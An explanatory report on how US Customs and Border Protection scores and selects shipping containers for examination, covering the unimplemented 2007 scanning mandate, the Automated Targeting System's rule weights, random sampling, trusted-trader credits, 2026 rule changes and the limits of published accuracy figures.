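# Risk-based cargo targeting and the US mandate to scan every shipping container

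## What happens to a shipping container at the US border?

Risk-based cargo targeting means using data about a shipment to decide whether customs officers should look inside it. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses such data to assess every sea container bound for the United States. It takes X-ray or gamma-ray images of a small share and opens some. A 2007 law requires every container to be imaged and checked for radiation at a foreign port before it is loaded onto the ship, but DHS has never implemented this requirement.

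The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, put the number of containers entering the United States at about 12 million a year in *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* (2016). A CBP web page archived in January 2021, *Cargo Security and Examinations*, gave "more than 11 million". Newer figures come from the trade press, which counts in twenty-foot equivalent units (TEU), so a standard forty-foot container counts as two. Imports reached 25.4 million TEU in 2025, according to *U.S. Container Imports Set to Break Pandemic-Era Record Ahead of Tariff Deadline* (Schuler, 2026). Because most containers at sea are forty-footers, that is roughly 13 million containers, perhaps somewhat more. Imports grew only 0.8 percent over the first nine months of 2026, although Global Trade Magazine (2026) reported the busiest September on record.

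### From the factory to the port gate

Before a container of garden furniture leaves for Los Angeles, workers at the factory or a nearby freight warehouse pack it and seal its doors. CBP influences this stage mainly through a voluntary programme, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism. Its members, including importers and carriers, agree to follow security practices such as proper sealing and let CBP verify them, in return for fewer examinations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes this arrangement and the steps that follow it in *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025).

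The importer and the ocean carrier must generally each send data to CBP at least 24 hours before loading. The importer submits an Importer Security Filing, with details such as the country of origin. The carrier submits a cargo declaration, which it usually draws from the bill of lading, its record of what it has agreed to carry and for whom. CBP's Automated Targeting System turns such data into a risk score, and officers add their own research.

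CBP's first chance to stop the furniture comes while it is still on the quay. Under the Container Security Initiative, CBP works with the customs services of host countries at 61 foreign ports, as of September 2024. Those ports accounted for 72 percent of US-bound cargo by volume in April 2022. CBP officers there try to resolve discrepancies in the data, and they can ask the host country to scan the container with a radiation detector or an imaging machine. If the result looks suspicious, they ask the host country to open the container. If it declines, CBP can issue a "do not load" order, which keeps the container off the ship, or let it sail and flag it for examination on arrival. Officers based in the United States can seek the same order from CBP's National Targeting Center in Virginia.

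Otherwise the terminal loads the container and the ship leaves. The carrier must send CBP a stow plan showing the position of every container on board within 48 hours after the ship leaves its last foreign port. CBP can use the plan to find containers that are not on any manifest. Coast Guard staff at the National Targeting Center told GAO that they often find such containers and alert the port of arrival. The Coast Guard also receives notice of the ship's arrival, usually 96 hours ahead, and can refuse the ship entry.

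In Los Angeles, the terminal unloads the container of furniture. If CBP has flagged it, officers hold it and may X-ray it. If the image shows something unusual, they may send the container to a centralised examination station, where officers unpack it and check the contents by hand. They seize any contraband and release the rest. If nobody has flagged the container, it passes a radiation detector and leaves the port without any US officer having seen the goods.

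CBP scores shipments, but its machines take images of containers, which complicates every percentage in this field. A shipment is one lot of goods from one sender to one recipient, and it may fill several containers or share one with other shipments, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2012). The difference also has practical effects. In *Hold up*, Szakonyi (2026) describes how a 17-day federal inspection of one container belonging to the glass importer Saverglass held up nine others on the same bill of lading.

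### What each check can reveal

Officials and journalists use the terms for these checks loosely. GAO distinguished screening from scanning in 2012, but a photo caption in its 2025 audit calls an X-ray machine "screening equipment".

*Screening* means assessing a shipment's risk from data about it, without touching the container. It can reveal a contradiction between two filings or a link to an earlier offence. It depends on what the importer and carrier choose to declare and what CBP already knows about them.

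*Scanning* means passing the closed container through either of two kinds of machine. A radiation detector registers radiation coming out of the container but produces no picture. An imaging machine sends X-rays or gamma rays through the container to produce a picture of the contents, so this kind of scanning is called *imaging*. An officer checks the picture for anything that does not fit the declared cargo. The picture may also show shielding that would keep radiation from reaching the detector.

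Officers still read the scan images themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* (2025) noted that CBP was working on algorithms to pick out suspicious images for officers but had not yet deployed them. In January 2026, Sabatino, a senior CBP official, told Congress in *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation* that the agency would spend part of a new allocation of more than $1 billion on AI to reduce manual image analysis.

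*Physical inspection* means opening the container and checking its contents by hand. It is slow, but it is how officers identify an odd shape in an image. *Targeting* is CBP's selection of shipments for closer checks, and *examination* includes both imaging and physical inspection of those shipments. Passing a radiation detector on the way out of the port does not count as an examination.

### How many containers reach each stage

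| Check | Share of inbound sea containers | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 100 percent, before loading | 2012 | GAO, citing CBP |
| Radiation detection | 99 percent, before leaving a US port | 2012 | GAO, citing CBP |
| Radiation detection | Every container | 2016 | CBO |
| Imaging | About 5 percent | 2016 | CBO |
| Imaging | 2 percent | Fiscal year 2024 | Congressional Research Service |
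| Physical inspection | No official figure | – | – |

The older imaging figure, 5 percent of 12 million containers, works out to 600,000 a year, while the newer one, 2 percent of 13 million, works out to 260,000. Either CBP now images less than half as many sea containers as it did a decade ago, or the two figures were counted differently, and it is unclear from the sources which is true. A real fall is plausible because CBP's recent purchases of imaging machines have gone largely to the land borders, where Congress has pressed for more scanning and officers seize most of the drugs. The "one in twenty" figure is therefore best read as the older one.

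CBP's latest total does not separate sea containers from rail cars and vehicles. Sabatino testified that officers used large imaging systems on more than 17 million of them combined in fiscal year 2025. Rail cars must make up a good part of that total. According to an official tally for fiscal year 2024, CBP imaged about 98 percent of rail cars and 2 percent of sea containers.

The share of containers that CBP opens is even less certain. Chirls states in *Mid-term money-saver*, a 2026 trade-press article, that the agency "physically inspects only 3-5%" of containers. He gives no source, and the range looks like the older figure for the share of containers imaged. It is also hard to reconcile with an imaging rate of 2 percent, because officers commonly open a container after seeing something questionable in an image. They can open one without imaging it first, so the higher figure is possible,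 but if most openings follow an image, the share must be below 2 percent.

All of this may have changed in 2026. On June 3 President Trump ordered CBP to crack down on importers headquartered abroad, and importers and customs brokers told Szakonyi that holds on cargo had since risen sharply. The government does not disclose how often it holds shipments, so their impression can't be checked against official figures.

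### Two promises of "100 percent"

In October 2004 CBP issued a list of "myths" about its work. One of them, according to Marine Link's *The 5% Myth* (2004), was that 95 percent of containers arriving at US ports go uninspected. CBP called the number misleading and said it reviewed *information* on 100 percent of cargo and used X-ray and radiation equipment on all cargo that presented a risk. FreightWaves' *CBP says it reviews data on all incoming containers* reported that, in the same statement, the agency dismissed a dramatic increase in physical inspections on arrival as "a waste of resources".

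Officers can assess the data on every container and still leave 95 percent of them without an image or a search. CBP and its critics both described this system correctly, but they disagreed about whether a container counts as "inspected" when officers have only assessed its data.

One section of the U.S. Code, *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, sets two different requirements. Subsection (a) requires DHS to screen 100 percent of containers arriving by sea from abroad, and to scan or search 100 percent of those it identifies as high-risk before they leave the US port. Subsection (b), the 2007 mandate, bars any container from entering the country unless it has gone through both an imaging machine and a radiation detector at a foreign port before loading. Subsection (a) would let a container with a low risk score travel from factory to shop without being imaged, but subsection (b)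 does not allow this.

CBO uses "scan" only for radiation detection and "image" for taking pictures, so its statement that CBP scans every container is accurate. A reader who takes "scan" in the statute's sense will wrongly conclude that the country met the mandate years ago.

The promise in subsection (a) is also imprecise, because its scope depends on how many containers count as high-risk. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025), an audit mainly of road and rail crossings, found that CBP requires 100 percent inspection of high-risk commercial vehicles and container cargo but has not clearly defined "high risk". An agency can meet such a target by examining more containers or by putting fewer in the category. Without a fixed definition, an outsider cannot tell which has happened.

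### The two fears behind the system

The first fear is that a container might hold a nuclear weapon or the material for one. In 2012, when there were no known cases of terrorists smuggling weapons of mass destruction in containers, CBP officials told GAO that they thought an attempt was relatively unlikely but that the result could be catastrophic.

The second is ordinary contraband, and there are many cases of it. In 2022 CBP and the Coast Guard found 20,000 pounds of dried khat, a controlled stimulant, in a container at the Port of Seattle. GAO reported in 2026 that even among companies in CBP's security programme, drugs figured in just under half of the security incidents between fiscal years 2020 and 2024.

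Two rates describe how well a risk score separates dangerous shipments from harmless ones. The *true positive rate* is the share of dangerous shipments that the score marks as high risk, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless shipments it marks as high risk. Suppose 10,000 shipments arrive and 10 of them contain drugs. The score marks 500 as high risk, including 8 of the 10 with drugs.

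- True positive rate: 8 of the 10 shipments with drugs, or 80 percent.
- False positive rate: 492 of the 9,990 shipments without drugs, or 4.9 percent.

Officers who examine all 500 will find drugs in only 8, or 1.6 percent. This percentage is a third measure, which people often mistake for the true positive rate. The summary of GAO's 2012 audit encourages this mistake by describing one of CBP's measures as the percentage of "shipments targeted as high risk that contain a threat". Because so few containers hold drugs, a score can catch most of the drugs even when about 98 of every 100 containers it flags are harmless.

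The true positive rate is also the harder of the two to measure. Officers who examine only the 500 will find the 8 but won't know about the other 2. Similarly, at the real border, the Congressional Research Service notes that no comprehensive data exist on the drugs that get through undetected. Random examination, in which CBP picks shipments by chance regardless of their score, is one way to estimate what the score misses.

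For drugs, that estimate is useful. If smugglers send 1,000 loads a year and the score catches 800, 200 reach the street. That is bad but can be improved, and a rule change that raises the number caught to 850 will eventually show up in the records. Success depends on how much officers intercept relative to the hours they work and the delay to honest traders. These figures are rough at present, and the Congressional Research Service notes that seizure data do not separate what imaging found from what dogs or informants found.

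No one is known to have shipped a nuclear weapon to the US in a container, so the true positive rate for nuclear weapons can't be calculated from experience, and every alarm so far has been false. A rate of 80 percent would be respectable for drugs, but here it would mean a one-in-five chance of missing the only shipment that mattered. Years without an attack are little evidence that the checks work, since there would also have been no attack if nobody had tried. Evidence has to come from other sources, such as trials in which testers send a harmless stand-in through the system and record whether anyone stops it. A government may also reasonably accept far more false alarms to catch a nuclear weapon than to catch a shipment of khat.

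Where a container is checked also matters more for bombs than for drugs. Finding drugs in Los Angeles keeps them off the street just as well as finding them at the port of departure. But CBO points out that a bomb could explode in a US port before its container is checked there.

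## How does customs decide which containers to examine?

To choose most of the containers that are examined, CBP officers research the shipments that the Automated Targeting System (ATS) scores as medium or high risk. Others are selected at random, whatever their score.

The system dates from 1999, and GAO's 2012 audit describes how it works. GAO visited six CBP targeting units, which covered 15 ports and about 60 percent of all shipments arriving by sea. The audit omits details that DHS considered sensitive, and CBP may have changed the system in the fourteen years since, so the audit is a better guide to the system's design than to its current settings.

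### The data behind the score

CBP gets its data under two rules. The 24-hour rule, named after its deadline, covers the ocean carrier's manifest, which combines the bills of lading for every shipment on the voyage. The carrier usually takes the manifest's descriptions of the goods from the shipper.

CBP's *Importer Security Filing and Additional Carrier Requirements* (2008) established the "10+2 rule", named for the ten items of information it requires from importers and the two it adds for carriers. The rule's stated purpose was to help keep terrorist weapons from reaching the United States. The importer's ten items are the seller, the buyer, the manufacturer or supplier, the party who will receive the goods, the firm that packed the container, the place where it was packed, the country of origin, the tariff code, and the identification numbers of the importer and the consignee. Most of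 these concern people who handled the goods before the carrier did, and a manifest may not mention them.

The carrier's two items are the stow plan and the container status messages. The messages report events such as loading, unloading and a change from empty to full. In principle, they let officers check the paperwork against the container's movements. If the messages show that a container became full in one city but the importer says a firm packed it in another, someone has made a mistake or lied.

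ATS combines all this into a single record for each shipment and compares it with intelligence and enforcement data. Because the record describes a shipment, CBP selects shipments rather than containers. If a suspicious shipment fills five containers, officers may examine one or all five. If it shares a container with other firms' goods, the X-ray image will show those goods too, although officers who open the container can concentrate on the suspicious shipment.

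### Adding up the points

ATS applies two kinds of rule to each record. A *strategic rule* checks for a general warning sign, or for a relationship between items in one or more records. A *tactical rule* responds to specific intelligence and typically checks one data field for an exact entry. CBP can generally change a tactical rule in time to act on a tip, but it tests strategic rules repeatedly first.

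The weight set is the group of rules that look for signs of terrorism and other suspicious activity. Some check whether a party to the shipment might be a known terrorist or a past offender. Others check whether the filing is complete, such as whether it gives the importer's address. Each rule has a weight, and a shipment's score is the sum of the weights of the rules its data match. ATS then places the shipment in a low, medium or high band.

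CBP keeps its real rules, weights and thresholds secret, so this example uses invented ones. The manifest for a container bound for Los Angeles lists 400 cartons of patio chairs weighing 19 tonnes in total, which is heavy for chairs. The importer has never brought in goods before. Its filing gives the manufacturer's name but no street address, and lists a packing warehouse that an informant mentioned last week. Scores below 50 count as low risk, 50 to 99 as medium, and 100 or more as high.

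| Invented rule | Kind | Weight | Match? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party may be a known terrorist or past offender | Strategic | 100 | No | 0 |
| An address is missing | Strategic | 25 | Yes | 25 |
| The importer has no earlier shipments | Strategic | 20 | Yes | 20 |
| The weight does not fit the declared goods | Strategic | 30 | Yes | 30 |
| The packing warehouse is the one the informant named | Tactical | 40 | Yes | 40 |
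| The importer belongs to CBP's trusted-company programme | Strategic | −40 | No | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **115** |

The furniture scores 115, which is in the high band. Without the informant's tip, it would have scored 75, which is medium. If the importer sent in the missing address, the score would drop to 90, also medium, because ATS takes account of amended data. The negative weight in the last rule is a guess. GAO found that shipments from trusted companies are more likely to end up in the low band, but not how the scoring produces that result.

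A drawback of adding points is that a missing address counts for 25 points whether the importer is new or has shipped chairs every week for ten years, unless somebody writes a separate rule that combines the missing address with the importer's history. And because the points come from paperwork, an honest newcomer with a careless clerk can score higher than a smuggler who has hidden drugs in a reputable firm's cargo.

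CBP makes larger revisions to the weight set when it gets new kinds of data. In February 2009 it brought together officers and other specialists to discuss how to use the 10+2 data in the weight set. It then designed five alternative versions and began using one in early 2011, without first showing that the new version was better at finding threats than the old one.

### What officers do with the score

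A shipment's risk band determines an officer's minimum duties. Officers at US ports must review the data on every medium-risk and high-risk shipment bound for their area. They must hold every high-risk shipment for examination unless further research removes the concern. CBP allows these exemptions sparingly, and the officer must be able to give specific reasons. Officers do not have to review or hold low-risk shipments, but five of the six units that GAO visited ran searches to make sure that someone reviewed every shipment.

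Officers can start by looking at which rules added points. They then search the web for a company or an address, and use a commercial database of public records to find a firm's locations, directors and registered vehicles. They can also look up foreign individuals in the State Department's visa and passport records. They record their conclusions in ATS, where officers at other ports can read them.

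In the furniture case, an officer might learn that the new importer is a subsidiary of a well-known retailer and that "19 tonnes" was a typing error for 9. That would explain two of the warning signs, but the informant's tip would probably still be reason enough to hold the container.

Officers can also examine shipments with scores too low to trigger an examination. After finishing their required reviews, officers at five of the six units ran their own searches, such as for all shipments of a certain product or from a certain country. Some of these searches were for drugs rather than weapons. An officer who knows about recent seizures can look for the same patterns in new arrivals. Staff at the National Targeting Center run daily nationwide searches and may have access to classified databases that officers at the ports lack.

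Officers at all six units told GAO that they started with the score but based their decisions on their own research. Officers at one unit thought that further automation could do harm because it would make less use of what they know about the trade at their port. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the knowledge they meant, such as what a normal load of frozen fish from a familiar exporter looks like, is hard to turn into a scoring rule.

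CBP images some containers to meet a target, so the number of examinations depends on more than the risk its software finds. In fiscal year 2008 CBP missed its target for the share of sea containers imaged, partly because rule changes had put fewer shipments in the high-risk band and officers had not made up the difference with discretionary examinations. CBP planned to increase those examinations, and in fiscal year 2011 it imaged 4.13 percent of sea containers against a goal of 3.80 percent.

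### Selection by chance

CBP also runs a Compliance Measurement Program, in which officers examine randomly chosen shipments to see whether they comply with security and trade laws. According to *Cargo Container Inspections* (Stana, 2006), a GAO director's statement to a Senate subcommittee, CBP planned to examine 30,000 shipments in fiscal year 2006. About 11 million containers arrived each year at the time, so this was very roughly one in 370.

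The programme is mainly used for measurement. If officers found drugs in 30 of the 30,000 shipments, they could estimate that about one in every 1,000 shipments contained drugs, including those that ATS rated low risk. They could then see how much better than chance the targeted examinations did. In March 2006 CBP could not yet make this comparison because it had no system that combined the two sets of results.

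Random selection at this scale is close to useless for catching a single very dangerous container. If one container among 11 million held a weapon, 30,000 random picks would have about a 0.3 percent chance of including it.

All six units that GAO visited also examined some containers regardless of risk. One method was to scan every seventh container unloaded from a ship. This method ignores the risk score but is not strictly random, because anyone who could influence the unloading order could keep a container from being selected.

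### Officers at foreign ports

CBP officers working abroad in the Container Security Initiative also use ATS to decide which containers to ask the host country to scan. They look mainly for weapons of mass destruction and other terrorist contraband.

The programme grew from 40 ports in early 2006 to 58 in fiscal year 2007, close to the recent figure of 61. The share of US-bound cargo passing through these ports has hardly changed. Stana put it at about 73 percent of containers in 2006, and it was 72 percent of cargo by volume in 2022. The two measures differ slightly, but they suggest that the first 40 ports already handled most of the traffic the programme reaches today.

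If the carrier and importer file at the deadline, CBP has only 24 hours at these ports to score the shipment, research it, make its request and get a result before the container goes aboard.

Officers at home and abroad use the same weight set, so if the rules underrate a certain kind of shipment, they underrate it at every port. An officer's own research or a random pick may still catch such a shipment.

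### Lower scores for vetted companies

Stana explained that some of the benefits of joining the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) could change how ATS scores a member's shipments, making both a close document review and a physical inspection less likely.

In a House debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism Pilot Program Act of 2023* (2024), Representative Correa said that more than 11,400 companies belonged to the programme in September 2024 and accounted for about 52 percent of cargo imports. Importers, carriers, customs brokers, port terminals and some foreign manufacturers can join. About 70 percent of members are small businesses.

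A company must first show that it meets CBP's minimum security criteria. CBP may then certify it based on its application. In the next stage, *validation*, CBP officers visit the company to confirm that its paperwork is accurate.

Because members ship so many containers, choosing theirs less often raises the chance that anyone else's will be chosen. Suppose CBP images 2 percent of all containers and members ship 52 percent of them. If a member's container were half as likely to be chosen as anyone else's, a ratio invented for this example, the rate would be about 1.4 percent for members and 2.7 percent for the rest. This is a sensible use of officers' time as long as members' cargo really is safer. But CBP vets a company's procedures rather than each container, and smugglers have a strong incentive to get their goods into a trusted company's cargo.

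### What CBP changed in 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14411 of June 3, 2026, led to two changes to this system. The order describes customs enforcement as essential to national security, foreign policy and the economy (Federal Register, 2026). CBP followed it with a request for comments in September and a binding rule in November. Both deal mostly with unpaid duties and false declarations, but they also affect the CTPAT programme and the data that CBP collects.

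CBP's September document, *Heightened Import Disclosures for Supply Chain Visibility* (2026), is an advance notice, which CBP uses to collect comments before it drafts a rule, so it has changed nothing yet. Comments were due by December 1, according to Bergeson's *CBP Seeks Comment on ANPRM Regarding New Requirements to Provide Greater Visibility* (2026).

One idea in the notice is for CBP to collect the documents that foreign exporters filed with their own customs services. If an exporter declared goods worth $100,000 and the American importer declared the same goods at $60,000, CBP could investigate the discrepancy. CBP asks whether importers should submit these documents every time or only keep them on file. It also asks whether to demand them at random, partly to find out how common violations are. Random demands would apply the Compliance Measurement Program's approach to documents.

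CBP also wants a better way to identify manufacturers. Importers now use a code derived from the manufacturer's or shipper's name and address. Several companies can share the same code, a company's code can change, and CBP does not always receive it early enough to be useful. Since 2022 CBP has run a voluntary test of identifiers issued by private organisations, and it is now asking whether it could make them compulsory.

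In the notice, CBP raises the possibility of stricter conditions for CTPAT members. It asks whether they should have to use technology that traces their supply chains, and whether they should let CBP see the results. It also asks what it would cost them to stop using foreign-controlled logistics platforms that the government considers a security risk, such as LOGINK.

Much of this information might come too late for the most important score. Importers file the customs *entry*, the declaration that lets goods into the country, up to 15 days after the ship has unloaded. Export papers filed with the entry could expose a false invoice but could not keep a weapon off a ship. CBP asks whether importers should file the entry sooner and whether the manifest should include the manufacturer's code. Whether the new data help the weight set or only help CBP collect duties depends largely on the answers.

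The November rule is further along. It concerns the *importer of record*, the party responsible for entering goods through customs, and it carries out Section 2 of the June order, according to EconoTimes' *US Customs sets new requirements for foreign importers of record* (2026). From January 5, 2027, a foreign importer of record must either hold CTPAT validation or send its entries through a licensed customs broker that does. Newsroom America's *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record* (2026), which draws on a bulletin from the freight company Flexport, gives the main terms:

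- A company counts as a US importer if US citizens or permanent residents hold at least 51 percent of it as beneficial owners, or if it directly owns significant US real estate that is free of debt.
- Brokers must check documents such as corporate charters and financial statements before filing for a client that says it qualifies.
- If a validated broker files for a foreign party that neither owns nor is buying the goods, the broker must itself act as importer of record.

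CBP's reason for the rule is lost revenue. Its audits found that foreign importers of record had cost the government $1.16 billion between January 2020 and August 2026, of which it recovered about $35.7 million, or 3 percent. Debts are hard to collect from a company with no assets in the United States, and the rule gives CBP a broker it can reach there.

Freight companies object to the timetable. The STAT Trade Times' *AfA urges CBP to delay new foreign importer rules* (2026) reports that the Airforwarders Association wants a delay until July 2027. Its chief executive complained that businesses were given 60 days in peak season to change their arrangements, and that the rule takes effect the day public comments close. Brokers can ask for more time, but only until May 6. Some are already advertising for the new business. TLR's *Client Alert* (2026) tells foreign importers that the firm is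 a validated broker and that they should start preparing.

Until now, companies joined CTPAT to get fewer examinations. The rule will require foreign companies to join if they want to file their own entries, and the order behind it treats such companies as a problem. If CBP gives them the usual credit in ATS, their shipments will get lower risk scores than before. Whether the lower scores are justified depends on how thorough the validation visits are, and the rule could greatly increase demand for those visits.

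The June order also requires DHS to confirm that active importers comply with its rules and disclosure requirements, according to another CBP notice in the Federal Register. This matters for scoring because the importer's number is one of the ten items in the security filing, and a rule that looks up an importer's history is of little use if the number belongs to a company that doesn't exist.

### Learned models of customs fraud

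In the weight set, specialists decide what each warning sign is worth. A *learned model* estimates this from past examinations whose results are known. Some learned models also add up points, so the two approaches can look alike. Others can detect that two details, each harmless alone, are suspicious in combination, such as a low price for a certain product from a certain country. Expert rules include such a combination only if someone has thought of it.

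A well-known early example is DATE, which Kim, Tsai, Singh and colleagues presented in 2020. It is designed to detect customs fraud, especially by importers who understate the value of goods to pay less duty. Its inputs include the importer, tariff code, country of origin, weight, declared value and tax from the import declaration. It learns from past declarations for which inspectors recorded whether they found fraud and how much extra duty they collected.

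DATE first builds many decision trees, each of which sorts declarations through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each route through a tree describes a combination of features, such as "low value per kilogram, from this country, through this office". The model turns these combinations into lists of numbers. A neural network then learns how much weight to give each combination, based on the importer and the goods.

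For each declaration, the network predicts the probability of fraud and the extra revenue an inspection would bring in. It is trained to minimize the sum of the errors in both predictions, so it learns the two tasks at once. The revenue prediction is included because customs services care about the size of a fraud. A declaration with a 90 percent chance of hiding $50 in unpaid duty is worth less of an inspector's time than one with a 40 percent chance of hiding $20,000.

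Kim and colleagues tested DATE on part of a five-year set of import records, in which 2.24 percent of the test declarations were fraudulent. Of the 1 percent that DATE ranked highest for inspection, 92.7 percent were fraudulent, about 41 times the rate expected from random selection. Inspecting that 1 percent would have recovered 49.3 percent of the revenue recoverable by inspecting every declaration.

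The researchers also discussed how the Nigeria Customs Service might use the model, in collaboration with the World Customs Organization. But they tested it on past records, not on traders who could adapt to it, and the results don't show that a similar model would be as good at finding drugs or weapons. An importer who understates a price puts the false number in the declaration, where a model can compare it with thousands of others, but a smuggler who hides cocaine behind correctly declared bananas leaves the declaration looking normal.

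Learned models also need examples to train on. Customs services have many confirmed cases of fraud but no known case of a nuclear weapon in a container, so for that threat CBP has to rely on its specialists' judgement or on substitutes for real cases. A model trained only on shipments that officers chose to examine learns little about the kinds they ignore. Random examinations would help fill that gap.

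CBP's public statements suggest that it has moved cautiously on AI. In September 2024, Representative Guest told the House that DHS contracts had supported research into machine learning to assist CBP, according to the Congressional Record. In its September 2026 notice, CBP said that it was "evaluating" AI tools to identify illegal transshipment, in which traders send goods through a third country to hide where they came from. It also asked companies how their existing tracing tools use AI. CBP does not mention the weight set in the notice, so it is unclear from the notice whether learned models now contribute to the national security score.

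## Does the risk score find the shipments it is meant to find?

The best public evidence on the score's accuracy is more than a decade old, and at first sight it is discouraging. GAO's 2012 audit published CBP's results for summer 2011 through spring 2012. Of the examined shipments in which officers found a threat, the weight set had marked 6.3 percent as high risk and the other 93.7 percent as medium or low. Of those in which officers found no threat, it had marked 3.6 percent as high risk.

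The true positive rate of 6.3 percent is 1.75 times the false positive rate of 3.6 percent. Suppose officers examined 101,000 shipments and found a threat in 1,000 of them. At CBP's rates, the score would have marked 63 of those 1,000 as high risk, along with 3,600 of the 100,000 harmless ones. If CBP had instead picked the same number of shipments at random, about 36 would have contained a threat, rather than 63.

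A ratio of 1 would mean that the score was no better than random selection. A ratio of 1.75 means the score carries some information, but not much for a system that GAO called central to CBP's strategy for container security. In the example, 1.7 percent of the shipments marked as high risk contain a threat, compared with 1 percent of all examined shipments.

### Why the two rates are weak evidence

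CBP could not test the score on real terrorist weapons because it had never found one in a container. A consulting firm that CBP hired in 2005 therefore defined stand-ins called "proxy positives". These were shipments whose materials or behaviour the firm believed were similar to those of a terrorist shipment in physical attributes, magnitude and intent. GAO pointed out that nobody could validate the choice of stand-ins.

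A stand-in can make the score look better or worse than it really is. A gang that smuggles guns may send dozens of loads and have a record of past offences for the rules to match. Someone who wants to send one bomb might use a respectable company with no record, and a score that was good at finding the guns could miss it. Or the bomb might trigger a rule, based on a terrorist watch list, that gun smugglers never trigger. CBP was itself unsure of its definitions, and after the 2011 update it set up working groups to redefine "national security" and revise the stand-ins to match.

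Officers found every threat counted in the 93.7 percent, because they examined those shipments for some other reason, such as their own research or a random pick. The figure measures only how the score performed, not the share of threats that got through, since CBP has never relied on the score alone.

A larger problem is that both rates leave out the shipments nobody examined, which were the great majority. Suppose the 101,000 examined shipments came from a total of 2.5 million, so that the share examined was close to the 4 percent of containers that CBP imaged in fiscal year 2011. Suppose also that officers examined every shipment marked as high risk. How good the score looks then depends on how many threats were hidden in the other 2,399,000 shipments. The table shows the results for three guesses.

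| Assumed threats among unexamined shipments | Threats in total | Share marked as high risk | Compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 24,990 | 0.25 percent | 1.7 times as good |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,399 | 1.9 percent | 13 times as good |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,240 | 5.1 percent | 35 times as good |

The share of threats marked as high risk is below 6.3 percent in every row, because the unexamined threats now count too. But in two of the three rows the score beats random choice by far more than the published ratio of 1.75 to 1. That ratio compares high-risk shipments with others that officers had also chosen to examine, often because the shipments looked suspicious. If officers choose well, those other shipments contain more threats than average, which lowers the ratio. So the score could be a much better guide than it appears from the ratio and still mark only a tiny share of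 all threats as high risk.

The false positive rate also excludes high-risk shipments that officers clear without an examination. For example, if the score marks a shipment because its sender shares a name with someone on a terrorist watch list, and an officer establishes that the sender is a different person, that false alarm is not counted.

GAO gave the percentages without the number of shipments behind them, so it is hard to judge how much they reflect chance. If CBP had found 1,000 threats, the range of error around the 6.3 percent would be roughly 5 to 8 percent. If it had found only 100, the range would be about 2 to 13 percent, which includes 3.6 percent, so the score's apparent advantage could be due to chance.

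Comparing the weight set with its earlier version does not show whether the update that added the 10+2 data made the score better or worse, either. From late fiscal year 2009 until the end of the following year, the earlier version had a true positive rate of roughly 20 percent, while the new version's was generally below 10 percent. But CBP officials told GAO that they had assessed the two versions by different methods, and GAO concluded that no meaningful comparison was possible.

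A fair comparison of two versions needs more than their true positive rates, even when both are measured by the same method. A version that marks twice as many shipments as high risk will usually catch more threats for that reason alone. In its reply to *Cargo Targeting and Examinations* (2010), an audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General, CBP described software it had for plotting a curve of the true and false positive rates at every possible threshold. If one version's curve lies above the other's throughout, that version is better at any threshold. The pair of rates that GAO published is a single point on such a curve.

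### Learning only from examined shipments

The gap in the data affects the measurement of accuracy. It can also keep the score from improving, because CBP uses the results of past examinations to revise its rules.

Suppose smugglers have been hiding cocaine in frozen fruit, and the rules add points for fruit. Officers examine a lot of fruit, occasionally find cocaine, and record it, so analysts conclude that the rule is sound. Then the smugglers switch to ceramic tiles. The rules add no points for tiles, so officers rarely open them, and CBP's records on tiles look much the same whether or not they contain cocaine.

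Insurers have the same problem with fraudulent claims, because they confirm fraud only in the claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulates an insurer that always investigates the claim its model rates most likely to be fraudulent. Each claim had two features, measured from 0 to 1, and the model had to estimate how strongly each one predicted fraud. The two features mattered equally, but the model initially gave the first too much weight.

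The insurer always chose claims in which both features were at their maximum. It could learn from these how much the two features mattered together, but not how much each mattered separately. Over 50 runs of 1,000 investigations each, its estimates settled on the wrong values. More investigations would not have helped, since every one gave the same kind of information. A customs service that examined only heavy cargo from new importers would likewise never learn whether the cargo's weight or the importer's newness was the warning sign.

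To correct this problem, Revelas and colleagues chose claims by lottery, with better odds for the more suspicious ones. A claim with a predicted fraud probability of 40 percent was four times as likely to be chosen as one with 10 percent, but any claim could be chosen. In simulations where the model had the right general form, it learned the correct weights with this method. The researchers left a proof for future work and noted that a comparison on real data would require a set of claims that insurers had investigated at random.

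### Estimating what the score misses

GAO recommended in 2004 that CBP run a programme of random examinations that ports could not waive. GAO later reviewed the Compliance Measurement Program and judged its sampling statistically valid. In 2008 CBP introduced the Cargo Enforcement Reporting and Tracking System (CERTS), which records examination findings and made it easier to compare the results of random and targeted examinations.

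To illustrate such an estimate, suppose ten million shipments arrive in a year and the score marks 100,000 as high risk. Officers examine all of those and find drugs in 500. They also examine 30,000 drawn at random from the other 9.9 million and find drugs in 15.

- Drugs turned up in 15 of 30,000 random examinations, or 1 in 2,000.
- At that rate, the 9.9 million shipments contained about 4,950 loads of drugs.
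- The total was therefore about 5,450 loads, of which the score marked 500, so its true positive rate was about 9 percent.

Without the random sample, CBP would know about the 500 loads but not whether they were most of the traffic or a small part of it. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 15 finds. Allowing for chance, the number of unmarked loads could be between about 2,800 and 8,200, which puts the true positive rate between 6 and 15 percent. That range is still narrow enough to distinguish a score that catches a tenth of the drugs from one that catches half.

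If officers find no drugs in the random sample, dividing 3 by the number of examinations gives a rough upper limit on the share of all shipments containing drugs that an examination would reveal. After 30,000 examinations, CBP could be about 95 percent confident that this share was below 1 in 10,000, which would still allow for nearly 1,000 loads among 9.9 million shipments.

The rarer the threat, the larger the sample must be. The next table gives the approximate number of random examinations needed for two purposes.

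| True rate among unmarked shipments | For a 95 percent chance of at least one find | To estimate the rate to within about half either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.5 million |

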